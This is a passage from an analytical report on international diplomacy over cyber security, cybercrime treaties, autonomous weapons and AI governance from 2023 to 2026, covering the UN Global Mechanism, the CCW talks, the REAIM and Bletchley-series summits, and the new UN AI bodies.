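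At the Global Mechanism's organisational session on 30 and 31 March 2026, members elected Egriselda López, El Salvador's ambassador to the UN, as the first chair. They adopted the General Assembly's rules of procedure, except that all decisions "shall be taken based on the principle of consensus", according to a UN transcript. They disagreed about who should appoint the co-facilitators, who run the thematic groups. Digital Watch's *3rd meeting of the organisational session of the Global Mechanism* (2026) reports that Russia, Iran, China and Belarus did not want the chair to choose them. The session ended without agreement on this or on the agenda.

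López went ahead with the appointments, and the first plenary, from 20 to 24 July, adopted the agendas for 2026 and 2027. UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security*, a set of meeting summaries from the UN's disarmament research institute, lists Australia and Egypt as leaders of the group on new threats to critical infrastructure, and Malaysia and the Netherlands as leaders of the group on capacity-building. Nicaragua and Venezuela still argued that all members should have elected the four leaders or approved them by consensus.

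The debate was familiar. Many delegations said their main worries were ransomware, attacks on undersea cables and the use of AI to find software flaws. Some asked the forum not to repeat the UN's separate discussions on AI. Russia again pressed for binding agreements, according to NAMIB's *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026).

The forum has restricted outside experts more than its own members. Of the 92 organisations that applied to attend the plenaries, 50 could not take part because states objected to them. One was Chatham House, the London foreign policy institute. Global Partners Digital's *Joint Multistakeholder Statement on the Objections to the Participation of Stakeholders* (2026) says that a single state, which it does not name, raised a large majority of the objections and gave no reasons. López consulted the objecting governments, but none changed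 its position. Defenders of the procedure point out that every state accepted it in 2025, but the text they accepted also encourages members to use it judiciously.

Organisations without accreditation may still get into the thematic groups, because the objections do not formally apply to informal meetings. Some delegations dispute this and want the same rules for all meetings. According to UNODA, the two groups are due to first meet from 7 to 11 December 2026. López proposed their topics at the end of August, invited nominations for a pool of experts in September and circulated guiding questions in mid-November. Experts will therefore have more access to the meetings where members exchange ideas than to those where they adopt texts.

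### No new norm since 2015

The Global Mechanism inherited the eleven norms of 2015, and no UN group has added a twelfth. The two reports of 2021 explained the existing norms and gave medical facilities and the technical systems that keep the internet running as examples of critical infrastructure. This came close to the protection that the Global Commission had proposed for the "public core". But in July 2025 Gafoor removed a list of sectors such as health care and energy from a related passage after Russia objected to naming them. The United States also raised the problem of dormant malware in foreign infrastructure, but members could not agree on it, and the final report does not mention it.

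Opening the talks to all states cannot be the main reason for the standstill, since the smaller GGE also ended without a report in 2017 and added no norms in 2021. Both large camps have reasons to block additions to the norms. Western governments want states to carry out the existing norms first, and suspect that new ones would lead to the treaty they have long opposed. Russia and its partners want new binding rules and resist anything that makes the voluntary norms look sufficient. Singapore and Indonesia argued that states could develop new norms while carrying out the existing ones, because trying to apply the existing norms would reveal the gaps. Under a consensus rule, each camp could block what the other wanted.

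The talks also did not visibly restrain the governments taking part. On 24 February 2022, about an hour before Russia invaded Ukraine, attackers disabled tens of thousands of satellite modems in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, on a network run by the American company Viasat. The European Union, Britain and the United States blamed Russia that May. Russian diplomats attended an OEWG session a month after the attack and continued to take part until the talks ended.

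### Two cybercrime treaties

Governments did write new binding law on cybercrime, and they could vote during the negotiation. An older treaty, the Budapest Convention, already covered the subject. The Council of Europe, a regional organisation, began drafting it in 1997 with help from Canada, Japan, South Africa and the United States, and opened it for signature in Budapest on 23 November 2001. Members of the convention must make hacking, computer fraud and similar acts crimes, give their police powers to secure data, and help one another obtain electronic evidence.

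Russia never signed the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, although it belonged to the Council of Europe until 2022. It objected especially to a clause that lets police obtain data stored in another country without asking that country's government, if a person entitled to disclose the data consents. China and India also stayed out. Governments that are not Council members and did not help draft the convention can join only if every existing party agrees to invite them.

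In December 2019 the General Assembly approved a Russian proposal for a UN cybercrime treaty by 79 votes to 60, with 33 abstentions. Most Western governments voted against it. At Brazil's suggestion, the Assembly later required the drafting committee to decide matters of substance by a two-thirds majority if it could not reach consensus. The committee first met in February 2022 and finished on 8 August 2024, and the Assembly adopted the treaty without a vote that December. The drafting took two and a half years, compared with more than four for the Budapest Convention, but the UN negotiators could borrow from that convention and from earlier UN treaties on organised crime and corruption.

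| | Budapest Convention | UN convention |
|---|---|---|
| Opened for signature | 23 November 2001 | 25 October 2025, in Hanoi |
| Open to | Council of Europe members, states that helped to draft it and invited states | Every state |
| Participation | About 80 parties | 72 signatures at the Hanoi ceremony |
| Ratifications needed to take effect | 5, reached in 2004 | 40 |
| Offences found only in this treaty | Copyright infringement | Grooming of children, sharing intimate images without consent, laundering the proceeds |
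| Sharing of electronic evidence | For any crime | For the treaty's offences and any crime with a maximum sentence of at least four years |

The committee's ability to vote changed the result. On the last day, Iran asked the committee to delete the clause that forbids reading the treaty as permitting the suppression of human rights, such as freedom of expression. The committee refused by 102 votes to 23, with 26 abstentions. Under the OEWG's consensus rule, Iran could have held out until the others dropped the clause or abandoned the treaty. The final text also omits the offences of extremism and incitement to subversive activities that Russia had included in its 2021 draft.

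Human rights groups still opposed the treaty. Human Rights Watch warned that the four-year threshold depends on each country's own laws, and some governments impose such sentences for criticising officials or for same-sex relationships. A state could then ask other states for private messages as evidence. The treaty lets a government refuse a request it believes is meant to punish someone for their political opinions, religion or sex, but does not require it to. Technology companies added that the text does not clearly protect researchers who break into systems in good faith to find flaws. Global Partners Digital opposes a binding treaty on state conduct in cyberspace and cites the convention as an example of what negotiating one could produce.

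The danger comes from the UN treaty's open membership as well as its wording. Members of the Budapest Convention can request evidence from one another for any crime, however minor, which is broader than the UN treaty allows, but they can keep out governments they do not trust. Any state can join the UN treaty and send requests to all the other members. This wider membership makes the treaty more useful against criminals who work across borders, but it also gives repressive governments a new way to seek evidence abroad.

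China, Russia, Britain and the European Union signed the UN cybercrime convention in Hanoi, and the United States did not. The convention takes effect 90 days after the fortieth ratification. The UN's convention against organised crime, which had the same threshold, took almost three years to take effect after its signing ceremony. States can sign the new convention until 31 December 2026 and join it after that. The Budapest Convention remains in force, so a government that belongs to both can choose which one to use when it requests help with an investigation.

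## Autonomous weapons between Geneva and New York, 2022 to 2026

The CCW's expert group on autonomous weapons began 2022 without a mandate to negotiate, and governments that wanted a treaty started using the General Assembly as a second forum while remaining in the CCW. In October 2022 Austria read a statement to the Assembly's First Committee on behalf of 70 states that wanted internationally agreed rules. In July 2023 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked governments to conclude a treaty by 2026. The treaty would ban autonomous weapons that operate without human control and cannot comply with the law of war, and regulate the rest. Guterres and the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, repeated the request together that October.

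### Three resolutions in New York

Austria led the work on a resolution in each of the next three years.

| Adopted | For, against, abstaining | Main decision |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 152, 4, 11 | The Secretary-General would collect views and report on them |
| December 2024 | 166, 3, 15 | Governments would hold informal consultations in New York in 2025 |
| December 2025 | 164, 6, 7 | The CCW group should finish its draft with a view to future negotiations |

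These totals overstate support for a treaty. None of the resolutions started negotiations, so a government with doubts about a treaty could vote for them with little risk. Russia voted against all three. The United States voted for the first two under President Biden and against the third under President Trump. India, which prefers to keep the subject in the CCW, voted against the first.

The consultations took place on 12 and 13 May 2025, and 96 countries attended. For the more than sixty UN members outside the CCW, this was the first UN meeting on the subject in which they took part as full members. Delegates had no authority to draft anything, but they could discuss matters that the CCW, a treaty on the law of war, handles badly, such as human rights, ethics and the risk that armed groups will acquire the weapons.

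The third resolution directed governments back to Geneva, so its sponsors were using the Assembly mainly to put pressure on the CCW. Support in Geneva grew. Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details of elements* (2025) records that 42 states declared in September 2025 that they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the expert group's draft. By August 2026 more than 70 had done so, 66 of them CCW parties, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026). The New York meetings may have contributed, but having a draft that governments could read and amend probably helped as much.

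### The expert group's draft

The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, put forward that draft in 2024. Diplomats called it the rolling text because he revised it as the talks went on. Over three years the group met formally for 30 days and held many informal meetings.

In the 18 December 2025 version of GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the group provisionally agreed to define a lethal autonomous weapon system (LAWS) as a combination of weapons and other technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention. Unlike Britain's earlier definition, this one depends on what the machine does rather than on how intelligent it is. Because a weapon has to perform all three tasks, a drone whose pilot picks out a tank before the software takes over for the final approach would probably fall outside the definition.

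The CCW draft rules had two tiers, as the ICRC had recommended in 2021. The ICRC wanted to ban weapons whose effects users could not sufficiently predict and weapons designed to attack people, and to limit all others. The draft's first tier was much narrower, banning only weapons that no army could use lawfully, for example because they are inherently indiscriminate. Since such weapons are already illegal, most of the draft's practical value lay in the second tier, which set conditions for using the remaining weapons, such as limits on the kinds of target and on the area and duration of an attack.

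Delegates at the September 2025 session argued about the meaning of the main condition, "context-appropriate human judgment and control". The phrase lets the required amount of human involvement vary with the situation, which is close to the legal duty Rosert and Sauer had recommended instead of a ban on a class of weapons.

### What the group cut in September 2026

The group adopted its report by consensus in the early hours of 5 September, at the end of its last session. The following week, Austria told a preparatory meeting that a few delegations had brought "partly fundamental changes" at the last minute. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) names Russia and the United States among the states responsible and lists what was lost. The second column below gives the likely consequences.

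| Change to the text | Likely consequence |
|---|---|
| References to design and development deleted | The rules bear on the soldier who uses the weapon more than on those who build it |
| Scope narrowed from all international law to the law of war | Human rights law, which also covers policing, drops out |
| Reference to ethical considerations deleted | The argument from human dignity loses its place in the text |
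| References to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability deleted | After an unlawful strike, investigators have less claim to know why the software chose its target |

Acheson (2026) reported in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* that the chair had already dropped language on predictability, traceability and reliability in a January revision. According to in den Bosch, states agreed instead in the final text that people must be able to understand a weapon's use and expected effects in different circumstances. This keeps part of the idea, but it is harder to turn into an engineering standard.

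The clause on human control remained in a looser form. The Turkish delegate called it "control and human judgment", wording in which only the judgment has to be human. According to a United Nations transcript, the delegate added that the clause created no legal standard beyond the existing law of war and did not require constant direct control. Türkiye also said the group's work should not become the basis for a binding instrument.

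In den Bosch called the report "a monumental result". That seems generous, although after a decade of dispute governments now had a definition that Russia accepted. The report required little of Russia, however. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a machine transcript of the preparatory meeting, the Russian delegate welcomed the report and said that states should decide for themselves how to exercise human control.

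The group recommended that the November review conference endorse its text and "decide by consensus" on further work. By agreeing to the consensus wording, supporters of a treaty weakened any argument that the conference could vote on the next mandate. By then, 70 of the 128 CCW parties favoured negotiations.

### The review conference of November 2026

The conference opened in Geneva on Monday 16 November under a Swiss president, Julien Thöni, and stalled at once when Russia blocked the agenda in a dispute over the rights of observers, as Arete News reported in *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). Observers include campaigners, the ICRC and states outside the CCW. According to Varella (2024), in *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society*, Russia had similarly refused in 2024 to confirm the rules of procedure unless other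 governments accepted limits on observers.

Two plans for a treaty were under discussion. About a dozen governments supported the seven-state proposal from October, which set a one-year deadline. A clear majority backed a slower plan to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By the middle of the week, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). The campaign has an interest in a high number, but the Swiss news service Swissinfo also reported nearly 100.

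The most detailed account of what followed is by Løvold, who works for an organisation that favours a treaty. It describes how the supporters weakened their text step by step.

| Time | Wording under discussion |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" appears as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
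| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | Negotiate a protocol, then an instrument presumed to be a protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding elements |
| About 2:00 on Saturday | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| About 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

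The supporters had already given up the promise of a binding text when Russia made its last objections, reportedly to the word "negotiate" and to the mention of prohibitions and restrictions. Delegates in the corridors said the head of the Russian delegation had no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations. This is hearsay, but it fits Russia's position in September, when it wanted the expert group to "remain a forum for discussions".

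The change of verb to "elaborate" matters less than campaigners suggest. UN bodies often use the word for drafting a treaty, as the General Assembly did in the Russian-sponsored resolution of 2019 that set up a committee "to elaborate" the cybercrime convention. The more serious losses were the commitment to a binding text and the option of voting. The 2019 resolution called for a convention, and the drafting committee could later vote on it. The CCW's parties can finish an "instrument" without making it binding, and any one of them can block it.

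The outcome is a small advance on earlier CCW mandates. In 2021 the parties told their group to elaborate "possible measures", and in 2023 to formulate "elements of an instrument". The group now has two years to produce the instrument itself. The Swiss foreign ministry called this "a significant step forward in the field of humanitarian disarmament" in a press release quoted in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). A Swiss diplomat had chaired the conference, so the ministry was also judging its own work. NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) reported that tired negotiators thought the deal better than nothing because it showed that the UN's disarmament process could still function.

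Supporters could have refused the final text. Fifty states had blocked a weak protocol on cluster munitions in 2011, but they already had a treaty of their own. In 2026 the supporters had no such treaty, and a refusal would have left the expert group without a mandate. But because they accepted the text, governments that are reluctant to leave the CCW can now say that the talks there must run until 2028.

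### American and Russian reasons

Russia told the preparatory meeting in September that existing law already applies fully to weapons that use AI, and that it saw no "convincing arguments" for new preventive restrictions or prohibitions. It also said the weapons have large advantages and could reduce the harm that fighting does. Russia called the CCW the best possible platform for the subject and said discussing it in other forums would be counterproductive.

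The American argument is similar. In May 2025, during the New York consultations, a Pentagon spokesperson told Reuters that the United States was not convinced existing law was insufficient, and that autonomous weapons might be less dangerous to civilians than conventional ones. A 2023 Pentagon directive requires autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The United States was also willing to write down prohibitions, provided they added nothing to the law it already accepted. In 2023 it had joined allies such as Britain and Japan in proposing draft articles for the CCW, based on existing law, that listed weapons states should not use.

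The law of war already forbids an army to use any weapon if it cannot tell whether the weapon will hit soldiers or civilians, so the argument that existing law is enough has some force. But that law was written for human decision-makers and does not settle how much of a decision a commander may leave to software. If each government decides this for itself, as Russia proposes, armies could apply the same rule in very different ways. Austria warned in September of "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations".

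Creutz (2026), in *Lethal autonomous weapon systems*, a paper from the Finnish Institute of International Affairs, sees innovation, military advantage and great-power status as the main considerations, though neither government emphasises them. Russia has also drawn most of the attention in the CCW, although the Straits Times' *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (2026) expected both countries to resist, and Swissinfo named the United States among the opponents of a specific negotiating mandate. Russia would not accept the wording on the table at about 2:00 on Saturday morning, so the United States did not have to show whether it would have blocked that wording alone.

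### A treaty without the main military powers

Michael Horowitz, who had questioned the campaign's plans in 2017, warned in February 2026 that UN talks could become "increasingly disconnected from on-the-ground realities". CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* quotes the warning, which came after the United States, Russia, China and Israel declined in Spain to sign a declaration on military AI. A treaty would not bind the main users of autonomous weapons if they stayed out of it, and their enemies, facing faster machines, might soon leave it.

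The record on landmines and cluster munitions only partly supports this argument. Both treaties changed what their members did, and most former producers of landmines stopped making them. But armies value autonomy more than they valued mines. The five countries that left the landmine treaty in 2025 and 2026 also all border Russia or Belarus, and an autonomous weapons treaty would face the same pressure in those countries.

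Stigma would also be harder to create. A mine in the ground proves that someone laid it, and unexploded submunitions prove what kind of bomb an army dropped. A drone that chose its own target leaves the same wreckage as one a pilot steered. Without records from inside the machine, outsiders could seldom show that an army had broken the rule, and the governments under suspicion would hold those records. This is one reason the deletion of traceability in September mattered.

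On the other side, a treaty would govern what its members buy, build and export. Governments could require suppliers to log each attack or to limit the area and time in which a weapon can operate, and companies that sell to many countries might then adopt these features generally. Small Wars Journal (2026) raised the possibility that other states could set the norms if the United States did not take a more active part. Members would also have to agree on rules for fighting beside allies that had not joined, the problem that led to Article 21 of the cluster munitions treaty.

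A treaty without the military powers would therefore probably affect procurement and law in its member states more than how the largest wars are fought. A text that included those powers would not obviously do better. The September report shows what Russia will accept, and Russia reads it as leaving the methods of human control to each state.

### Routes after November 2026

According to Transformer's *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* (2026), if states gave up on the existing talks, they could create new procedures within the UN or regulate outside it. States did not give up, so the existing talks remain a third route.

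| Route | Who favours it | How it would decide |
|---|---|---|
| An instrument in the CCW by 2028 | Russia, China and Britain want the work to stay there | Consensus |
| Negotiations under the General Assembly | Austria and its partners have built up support there, but Russia opposes any other forum | A vote, if consensus fails |
| A separate treaty | Campaigners who have given up on the CCW | Whatever rule the founders choose |

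China told the preparatory meeting that it supports developing rules by consensus within the CCW. Britain called the CCW "uniquely suited" to the task. Neither committed to a binding text. Pakistan and Austria had wanted the CCW to negotiate one, and in September Austria said that another mandate merely to deliberate would settle nothing. The new mandate is somewhat better than a purely deliberative one, but Austria could reasonably conclude that it did not get what it asked for.

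Supporters could also use Article 8 of the CCW, under which a majority of the parties, now 65 of 128, can oblige the UN Secretary-General to call a conference on a new protocol. The 70 parties that supported negotiations in September would have been enough. The parties would still have to decide how to adopt the protocol, and Russia and the United States would probably insist on consensus.

The numbers are more favourable in the Assembly. Even if it required two-thirds of the votes cast, a resolution to open negotiations would pass with 98 votes unless at least 50 states voted against it. Only six opposed the 2025 resolution. A few of the campaign's supporters, such as the Holy See, have no vote there, but the margin is wide. The Assembly took a similar step in December 2016, when it voted to convene the conference that wrote the treaty banning nuclear weapons, over the opposition of the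 United States, Russia, Britain and France. None of the nuclear-armed states has joined that treaty.

Løvold concludes that states serious about protecting people must now pursue binding rules elsewhere. A separate treaty is more feasible than it was in 2020, when only about thirty countries supported a ban and Rosert and Sauer advised campaigners to stay in the CCW. Norway opened the Oslo Process with 49 governments, and twice as many now support binding rules on autonomous weapons. A coalition would also start with a definition that the military powers helped negotiate and accepted, and it could restore the passages they removed.

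The coalition still lacks a government willing to set a date, choose the guests and pay for the meetings, as Canada and Norway did. Austria comes closest, having sponsored the resolutions in New York and hosted a conference in Vienna in April 2024 that drew more than 140 states. But at the September meeting it was still asking for a mandate in the CCW.

Waiting until 2028 would extend the CCW's work on autonomous weapons to fourteen years. When campaigners first asked for a ban in 2012, armies had not yet fielded these weapons. By September 2026, Human Rights Watch was citing growing reports of their use on the battlefield.

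## AI summits and the new United Nations AI bodies, 2023 to July 2026

Governments first discussed most AI questions, other than autonomous weapons, outside the UN. In 2023 the Netherlands invited governments, companies and researchers to The Hague to discuss military AI, and Britain invited a smaller group to Bletchley Park to discuss the most capable general-purpose models. The General Assembly began addressing both subjects in 2024. By July 2026 it had convened an exchange on military AI, appointed a scientific panel and opened a yearly dialogue on civil AI, while the summits continued.

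### The military AI summits

The first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) was held in February 2023, with South Korea as co-host. Its scope was wider than that of the CCW talks and included software that sorts intelligence or suggests targets to a commander. According to Just Security's *AI in the Military Domain*, the Dutch government also wanted to involve companies and other outsiders. Any state could attend except Russia, which the organisers excluded because of its invasion of Ukraine. More than 50 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a non-binding "Call to Action".

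The United States used the same meeting to launch its own Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which only governments could endorse. The final version of November 2023 lists ten measures, such as rigorous testing and the ability to switch off a system that behaves unexpectedly. The February draft had also asked states to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the American government dropped that clause. More than 50 governments had endorsed the declaration by late 2024. These like-minded states had relied on the United States to bring them together, and the American government has since suspended its work on the declaration, according to Just Security.

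At the second REAIM summit, in Seoul in September 2024, more than 60 countries endorsed a "Blueprint for Action" that included a clause on human control of nuclear weapons. The United States endorsed the blueprint, but China did not.

Support fell at the third summit, held in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Neither China nor the United States endorsed its text, "Pathways to Action". A Reuters story in Dawn, *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*, reported that 35 of the 85 countries present signed on the day. The list of signatories in the Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* later grew to 45, of which 31 belong to the Council of Europe and four are African. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, which had left or were leaving the landmine treaty, are not on the list, but Finland, which had also left, is.

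| Text | Backing | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Call to Action, The Hague, February 2023 | More than 50 countries | Endorsed |
| American political declaration, November 2023 | More than 50 countries by late 2024 | Led |
| Blueprint for Action, Seoul, September 2024 | More than 60 countries | Endorsed |
| General Assembly resolution, December 2024 | 159 for, 2 against, 5 abstaining | For |
| General Assembly resolution, December 2025 | 167 for, 5 against, 5 abstaining | Against |
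| Pathways to Action, A Coruña, February 2026 | 45 countries | Did not endorse |

Delegates told Reuters that tension between the United States and its European allies had made some governments hesitate to sign joint texts (Waldersee, 2026, *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*). *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from the Singapore research school RSIS, adds that the summit took place months late and lost momentum. It rejects the suggestion that the new UN talks had drawn states away from the summit, because the Netherlands and South Korea sponsored both.

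That is a good argument about the sponsors' intentions, but it does not explain what other governments did. China declined to endorse the texts of 2024 and 2026, yet voted for the Assembly's resolution in 2025. It may prefer the UN as a forum, or it may have found the resolution's weaker text easier to accept.

The A Coruña text is the most practical of the three. In REAIM (2026), governments recommend training for the people who operate military AI, legal reviews of AI-enabled weapons, records that let investigators trace a decision, and a named official responsible for AI in each relevant ministry. They also warn that rapid advances in AI, including superintelligence, may outpace the methods for checking that systems are safe. An expert commission set up by REAIM made five core recommendations in 2025, but RSIS finds only two of them in the text. The governments left out a binding agreement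 on human control of nuclear weapons, a permanent forum for dialogue and a central network of experts.

### What the General Assembly kept

Two months after the Seoul summit, the Netherlands and South Korea brought a draft resolution on military AI to the UN General Assembly. The Dutch government wanted better global agreements and was worried about issues such as who is responsible when AI makes a mistake, according to its *United Nations adopts Dutch AI resolution* (2024). Until then, governments had discussed the subject only in smaller groups outside the UN, according to UNODA's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain*. More than 60 delegations co-sponsored the draft, and only Russia and North Korea voted against it.

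The sponsors brought the subject to the UN General Assembly without asking it to endorse the Seoul text. The comparison below uses the resulting resolution, *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2024).

| Idea from REAIM | In the 2024 resolution |
|---|---|
| International law applies to military AI | Kept, in the first operative paragraph |
| Rules should cover the whole life of a system | Kept, from "pre-design" to decommissioning, including sale |
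| Companies and experts should take part | Kept, with a request for their written views |
| Richer countries should help poorer ones | Kept, as voluntary assistance |
| Humans should exercise judgment and control over force | Mentioned only in the preamble |
| Armies should test systems, train users and review legality | Left out |
| Humans should control the use of nuclear weapons | Left out |

The main decision was to ask the Secretary-General for a report on governments' views, "with specific focus on areas other than lethal autonomous weapons systems". This kept the new talks from competing with those under the CCW, but it split a subject that the REAIM summits had treated as a whole.

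The UN had kept most of the practical advice in the space debris guidelines, but on military AI it kept the principles and left out the advice. The sponsors probably chose this, since a first resolution that only collects views is easier to support. The references to design and development stayed in the Assembly's resolution, which Russia could vote against but not block, while similar references were dropped from the CCW's text of September 2026. However, the Assembly's resolution placed no duty on anyone, so states had less to lose by accepting its wording.

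The vote a year later was larger, but the opposition had changed. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States as voting against. The American delegation, which had supported the first resolution under President Biden, now said the new one risked leading to "centralized control over a critical technology". Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, links the change to President Trump's aim to win a race for dominance in AI. The resolution provided for only three days of discussion, so the objection was to what might follow.

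The Assembly also adopted a resolution on AI in the systems that control nuclear weapons, demanding that "human control and oversight" of those systems continue. This was stronger than anything in the A Coruña text. The resolution passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, and none of the nine nuclear-armed states supported it. Britain, France and the United States voted against it, although they had accepted similar language in Seoul a year earlier. A majority in a universal body can adopt a rule that a smaller forum has dropped, but only the nuclear-armed states can carry out this one.

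### The June 2026 exchange

UN members discussed military AI in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026. Klare (2026), in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, calls it the first such gathering under UN auspices. Participants discussed tools already in use, including the Maven Smart System, which had helped American forces choose targets in Iran that spring. Many worried that faster decisions would leave commanders less time to think and increase the risk of escalation. Proposals ranged from a binding ban on AI in targeting to a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill people. Russia opposed anything binding, and participants agreed on little except that more talks would be useful.

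The United States stayed away from the meeting, and Israel and most of the large technology companies that supply armies took no active part, according to *Human rights in the shadow of military exceptionalism* (Joris, Siatitsa and Falchetta, 2026). The meeting had thirteen sessions but gave only one hour to existing and proposed norms. Joris and colleagues, who work for the campaign groups ARTICLE 19 and Privacy International, criticise speakers for treating the data behind military AI as a neutral input, even when it comes from mass surveillance. They also found that governments hardly discussed companies' responsibilities, although companies provide the cloud services, models and maintenance.

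Any company could have attended in Geneva, so the UN did not shut out technical expertise as the cyber forum has. But the REAIM summits are held partly to involve companies, and this may be the hardest part of their work to reproduce in a diplomatic forum. Kenya announced during the Geneva week that it would host a fourth summit in Nairobi in April 2027, so the sponsors evidently do not intend to hand their work over to the UN.

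Most states in Geneva wanted a new UN process, and many saw an open-ended working group as the obvious choice. Just Security, which favours this, suggests that a consensus rule might attract the United States and Russia because they could block anything they disliked. That is probably correct about Russia, which said it would accept a consensus-based dialogue that included all the big powers. It is doubtful about the United States, because the current administration objects to any UN role. Earlier in 2026 it stopped the UN Disarmament Commission from putting emerging technologies on its agenda, even though the commission already decides by consensus. Russia proposed that the same commission handle military AI, while China supported a new process.

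A working group that decided by consensus could face the same dispute over the law of war as the cyber talks. Small delegations would also have to staff it alongside the cyber forum, the autonomous weapons talks and negotiations on several other subjects. In *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year*, Nguyen (2026) reported for the South Korean government that the First Committee supported a further "structured dialogue" on military AI with 171 votes in October 2026, after the period covered here.

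### From Bletchley Park to New Delhi

Civil AI followed a different course because its summits had no link to the UN. Britain convened the first in November 2023 for governments and companies worried about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration, which warned of possible "serious, even catastrophic, harm" in fields such as cyber security and biotechnology. Governments also commissioned a scientific report on the risks.

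| Summit | Who signed the main text | Emphasis |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU | Severe risks from frontier AI |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Ten countries and the EU at leaders' level | Safety, innovation and inclusion |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 signatories, including China, without the United States or Britain | Access, jobs, the environment and investment |
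| New Delhi, February 2026 | More than 80 countries, including the United States and China | Development and the sharing of benefits |

The Seoul summit of May 2024, which was separate from the military AI summit held there that September, produced the most specific promises. Sixteen companies from several countries, including one from China, promised to publish rules setting a limit on risk, and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below that limit. Twenty-seven countries and the EU signed a ministers' statement, this time without China. Some companies had not published their rules by the deadline, the Paris summit, and no government could penalise them for it.

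France renamed the series the AI Action Summit and combined it with announcements of new investment. The American vice-president, JD Vance, warned there against excessive regulation, and the United States did not sign the closing statement. Britain did not sign either, partly because it thought the text dealt too little with national security. India called its meeting the AI Impact Summit. AFP reported the result under the headline *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026).

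The summits' focus therefore moved from severe risks to general benefits in just over two years, and no universal body was involved. The series had no permanent membership, no secretariat and no founding text requiring consensus. Each host chose the name, the guests and most of the agenda. France wanted to show that Europe could compete in AI, and India wanted to speak for developing countries. The theory of the least ambitious programme explains part of what the signatories would accept, but not the themes that hosts chose before negotiations began.

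One objection is that wider membership might have weakened the summit text just as it could in the UN. The list of signatories grew from 28 countries to more than 80, so by New Delhi the summit resembled a universal forum except in its legal basis.

But the theme widened before the membership did. The Seoul leaders' declaration put innovation and inclusion beside safety, and only ten countries and the EU signed it. Even the governments that had been the keenest on safety changed their emphasis. In 2025 Britain and the United States both dropped the word "safety" from the names of their AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test models. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski, 2025) shows that international texts on AI habitually balance promises against dangers, and the Bletchley Declaration also mentioned "enormous global opportunities". Both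 themes were there from the start, and the later hosts changed the balance between them.

The technical work survived better than the summits' original theme. The safety institutes formed an international network, and the scientific report that governments commissioned at Bletchley Park has appeared regularly. Both have permanent staff whose work does not depend on the next summit host's priorities.

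### The merger into the OECD

Fifteen founding members, including the United States, India and the European Union, launched the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI) in 2020 to bring experts together on practical projects. It had 29 members when it merged in July 2024 with the AI work of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a larger organisation of mostly rich countries. The combined partnership had 44 members.

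GPAI's merger with the OECD did not place it under a universal body. New members must accept the OECD's principles on AI and be approved by existing members, and China belongs to neither organisation. The merger also changed less than a move to the UN would have, because the OECD had provided GPAI's secretariat from the beginning. GPAI gained a stable institution, and India, Brazil and other countries outside the OECD gained an equal place in its AI work, but they had to accept principles that OECD members had mostly written in 2019.

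The arrangement suits governments that already agree, but it does not help most countries, which still have no seat after the merger. In 2024, a UN advisory body examined seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN and found that 118 countries took part in none of them.

### How the UN bodies began

That gap was the main argument for a UN role, and at first the United States accepted some version of it. In March 2024 it sponsored the Assembly's first resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI, which passed without a vote. More than 120 other members backed the text, according to Global Issues' *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence* (2024). In September 2024 governments promised a scientific panel and a global dialogue in the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement on digital policy. They took another eleven months to settle how the panel and dialogue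 would work, and the Assembly adopted the terms without a vote in resolution 79/325 on 26 August 2025, according to a table of votes from Switzerland's foreign ministry (Swiss FDFA, 2025).

The agreement had ended by the time the Assembly appointed the panel in February 2026. It approved the panel's 40 members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The Assembly's voting rules did not allow the United States to block the panel.

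Neither new UN body took over an existing initiative. The Bletchley series did not pass its declarations or its scientific report to the UN, and the two UN bodies cover only civil AI, so they took nothing from the REAIM summits on military AI. The summits served mainly as an example, showing that governments would attend such meetings and pay for an expert report.

### Two scientific reports

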